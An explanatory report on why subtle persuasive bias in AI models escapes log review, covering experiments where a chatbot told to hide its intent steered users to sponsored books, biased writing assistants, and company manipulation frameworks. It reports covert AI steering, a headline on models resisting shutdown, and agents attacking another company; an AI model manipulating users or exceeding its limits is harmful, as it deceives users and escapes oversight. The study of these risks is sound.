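A slight push in one direction across millions of conversations is hard to see by reviewing them one at a time. An assistant might be a little more likely to put one side's best argument first or leave out a fact that helps the other side. Each answer could be accurate and polite, giving a reviewer no reason to object.

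*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) shows that such steering can go unnoticed by the people it affects. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of a catalogue of e-books as sponsored, then asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% of participants chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to promote them. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intention, 40.7% chose a sponsored book, and only 14.6% of participants reported noticing any bias.

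Satisfaction ratings wouldn't have revealed the steering. Participants were more satisfied with the chatbots than with the search page, and those persuaded by a chatbot were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered $1 instead. Bengio and colleagues cover a similar case involving writing assistants. In a study of 1,506 people, biased suggestions moved users' beliefs by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30% of participants detected the bias.

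A transcript of a chatbot recommending a sponsored book looks much like a transcript of it recommending any other book. Salvi and colleagues could detect that the chatbot was steering people toward sponsored books because they had chosen those books at random, so neutral advice would have led people to a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Political advice has no such baseline, because nobody knows what share of users would support a policy after a neutral conversation.

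A company can use deployment data to compare versions of its model. Suppose the old version puts the argument for a policy first in 50% of its answers about that policy, and the new version does so in 51%. One answer reveals almost nothing about this difference, because either version could easily have written it. With about 39,000 answers from each version, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It could also send the same stored questions to both versions, so that a change in what users ask doesn't distort the comparison. But it would find the difference only if it thought to measure the order of arguments.

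A company can't tell from the logs alone whether the new wording changes opinions. If 1% of users see the wording and it shifts agreement among them by 1 percentage point on average, agreement among all users shifts by 0.01 points. A randomised test that surveyed all kinds of users would need about 392 million people per group to detect this. Surveying only people who ask about the policy could reduce the number to about 39,000. The company would have to select them when they first ask, before they see an answer from either version, because the answers could affect who keeps asking. It would also have to run the survey outside the chat.

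If all of a company's models favour the same side, comparing one version with the next can't reveal the bias. Outside researchers could look for it by sending the same questions to several companies' models, although those models may share it too. To measure how the bias affects opinion, researchers would have to compare the models' users with people who used no assistant, or who used one deliberately made more balanced.

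### Are low measured rates reassuring?

Low rates are reassuring about the harms that the classifiers are designed to detect. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort beliefs in only 0.076% of Claude conversations, and an assistant that routinely pressed delusions or propaganda on its users should produce a much higher figure. The experiments are also somewhat reassuring. In their second study, Chen and colleagues found that a conversation with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than a campaign advert of 30 to 60 seconds, and voters already see many such adverts. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalising the arguments, which many people fear most, added less than half a point to the persuasive effect on average.

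There are two stronger reasons not to treat low rates as evidence of low persuasion risk. First, the rates count conversations in which something looks wrong, while persuasion seems to depend largely on factual claims that look normal. Second, a small effect can matter if it is concentrated. Changing the minds of 48,000 people would make little political difference if they were spread around the world, but it could decide a close election if most of them were in one country.

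A rate measured this year is also a poor guide to next year's model. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, that they believed to be equal in size. The later version was 3.5 points more persuasive, and its claims were less accurate. OpenAI's further training apparently caused the difference, and logs of the earlier version would not have shown it.

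Deployment logs record how people have used a system, but a risk assessment also has to consider how they could use it. A government or company that controls an assistant could give it new instructions shortly before an election. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that their most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. A year of harmless logs wouldn't rule out this kind of use, so companies still need experiments that test how persuasive a model can be.

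### How rules and company frameworks use this evidence

Evidence from real use could be important under European law. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Researchers can't ethically cause significant harm to participants, so experiments can show only that such harm is likely. Proof that it has happened would have to come from complaints, medical records or deployment logs.

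The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that signatories have to assess for their most capable models. The others are cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The Code also calls for signatories to keep gathering evidence after release, and suggests user feedback and privacy-preserving logging as possible methods. However, it doesn't prescribe a measure of belief change, so a company could monitor its users diligently without learning whether its model had influenced their opinions.

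Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. It covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations (quoted in Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) calls the threshold "exploratory" and presents the manipulation study as part of the same effort. The evidence Google has described in most detail therefore comes from experiments, not from live use of Gemini.

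Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) still lists harmful manipulation as a form of misuse. A slight bias that nobody intended would probably not count as misuse, even if it reached hundreds of millions of people. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement overall but objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

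OpenAI moved in the opposite direction in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the categories tracked under its Preparedness Framework. The original framework, from 2023, had tracked persuasion as one of four categories of severe risk, but the tests had a serious weakness. Chen and colleagues note that OpenAI rated its o1 model a "medium" persuasion risk mainly because of how persuasive people judged its messages to be, and such judgments rarely match the messages' actual effect. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations into misuse.

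Those investigations use deployment data to look for people who abuse ChatGPT, such as the operators of a covert propaganda campaign. They aren't designed to find a slight bias in the answers ChatGPT gives everyone else.

OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, reportedly because its agents had attacked another company and because of the hacking abilities of a new model, Astra (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). There was no indication that persuasion would return to the list.
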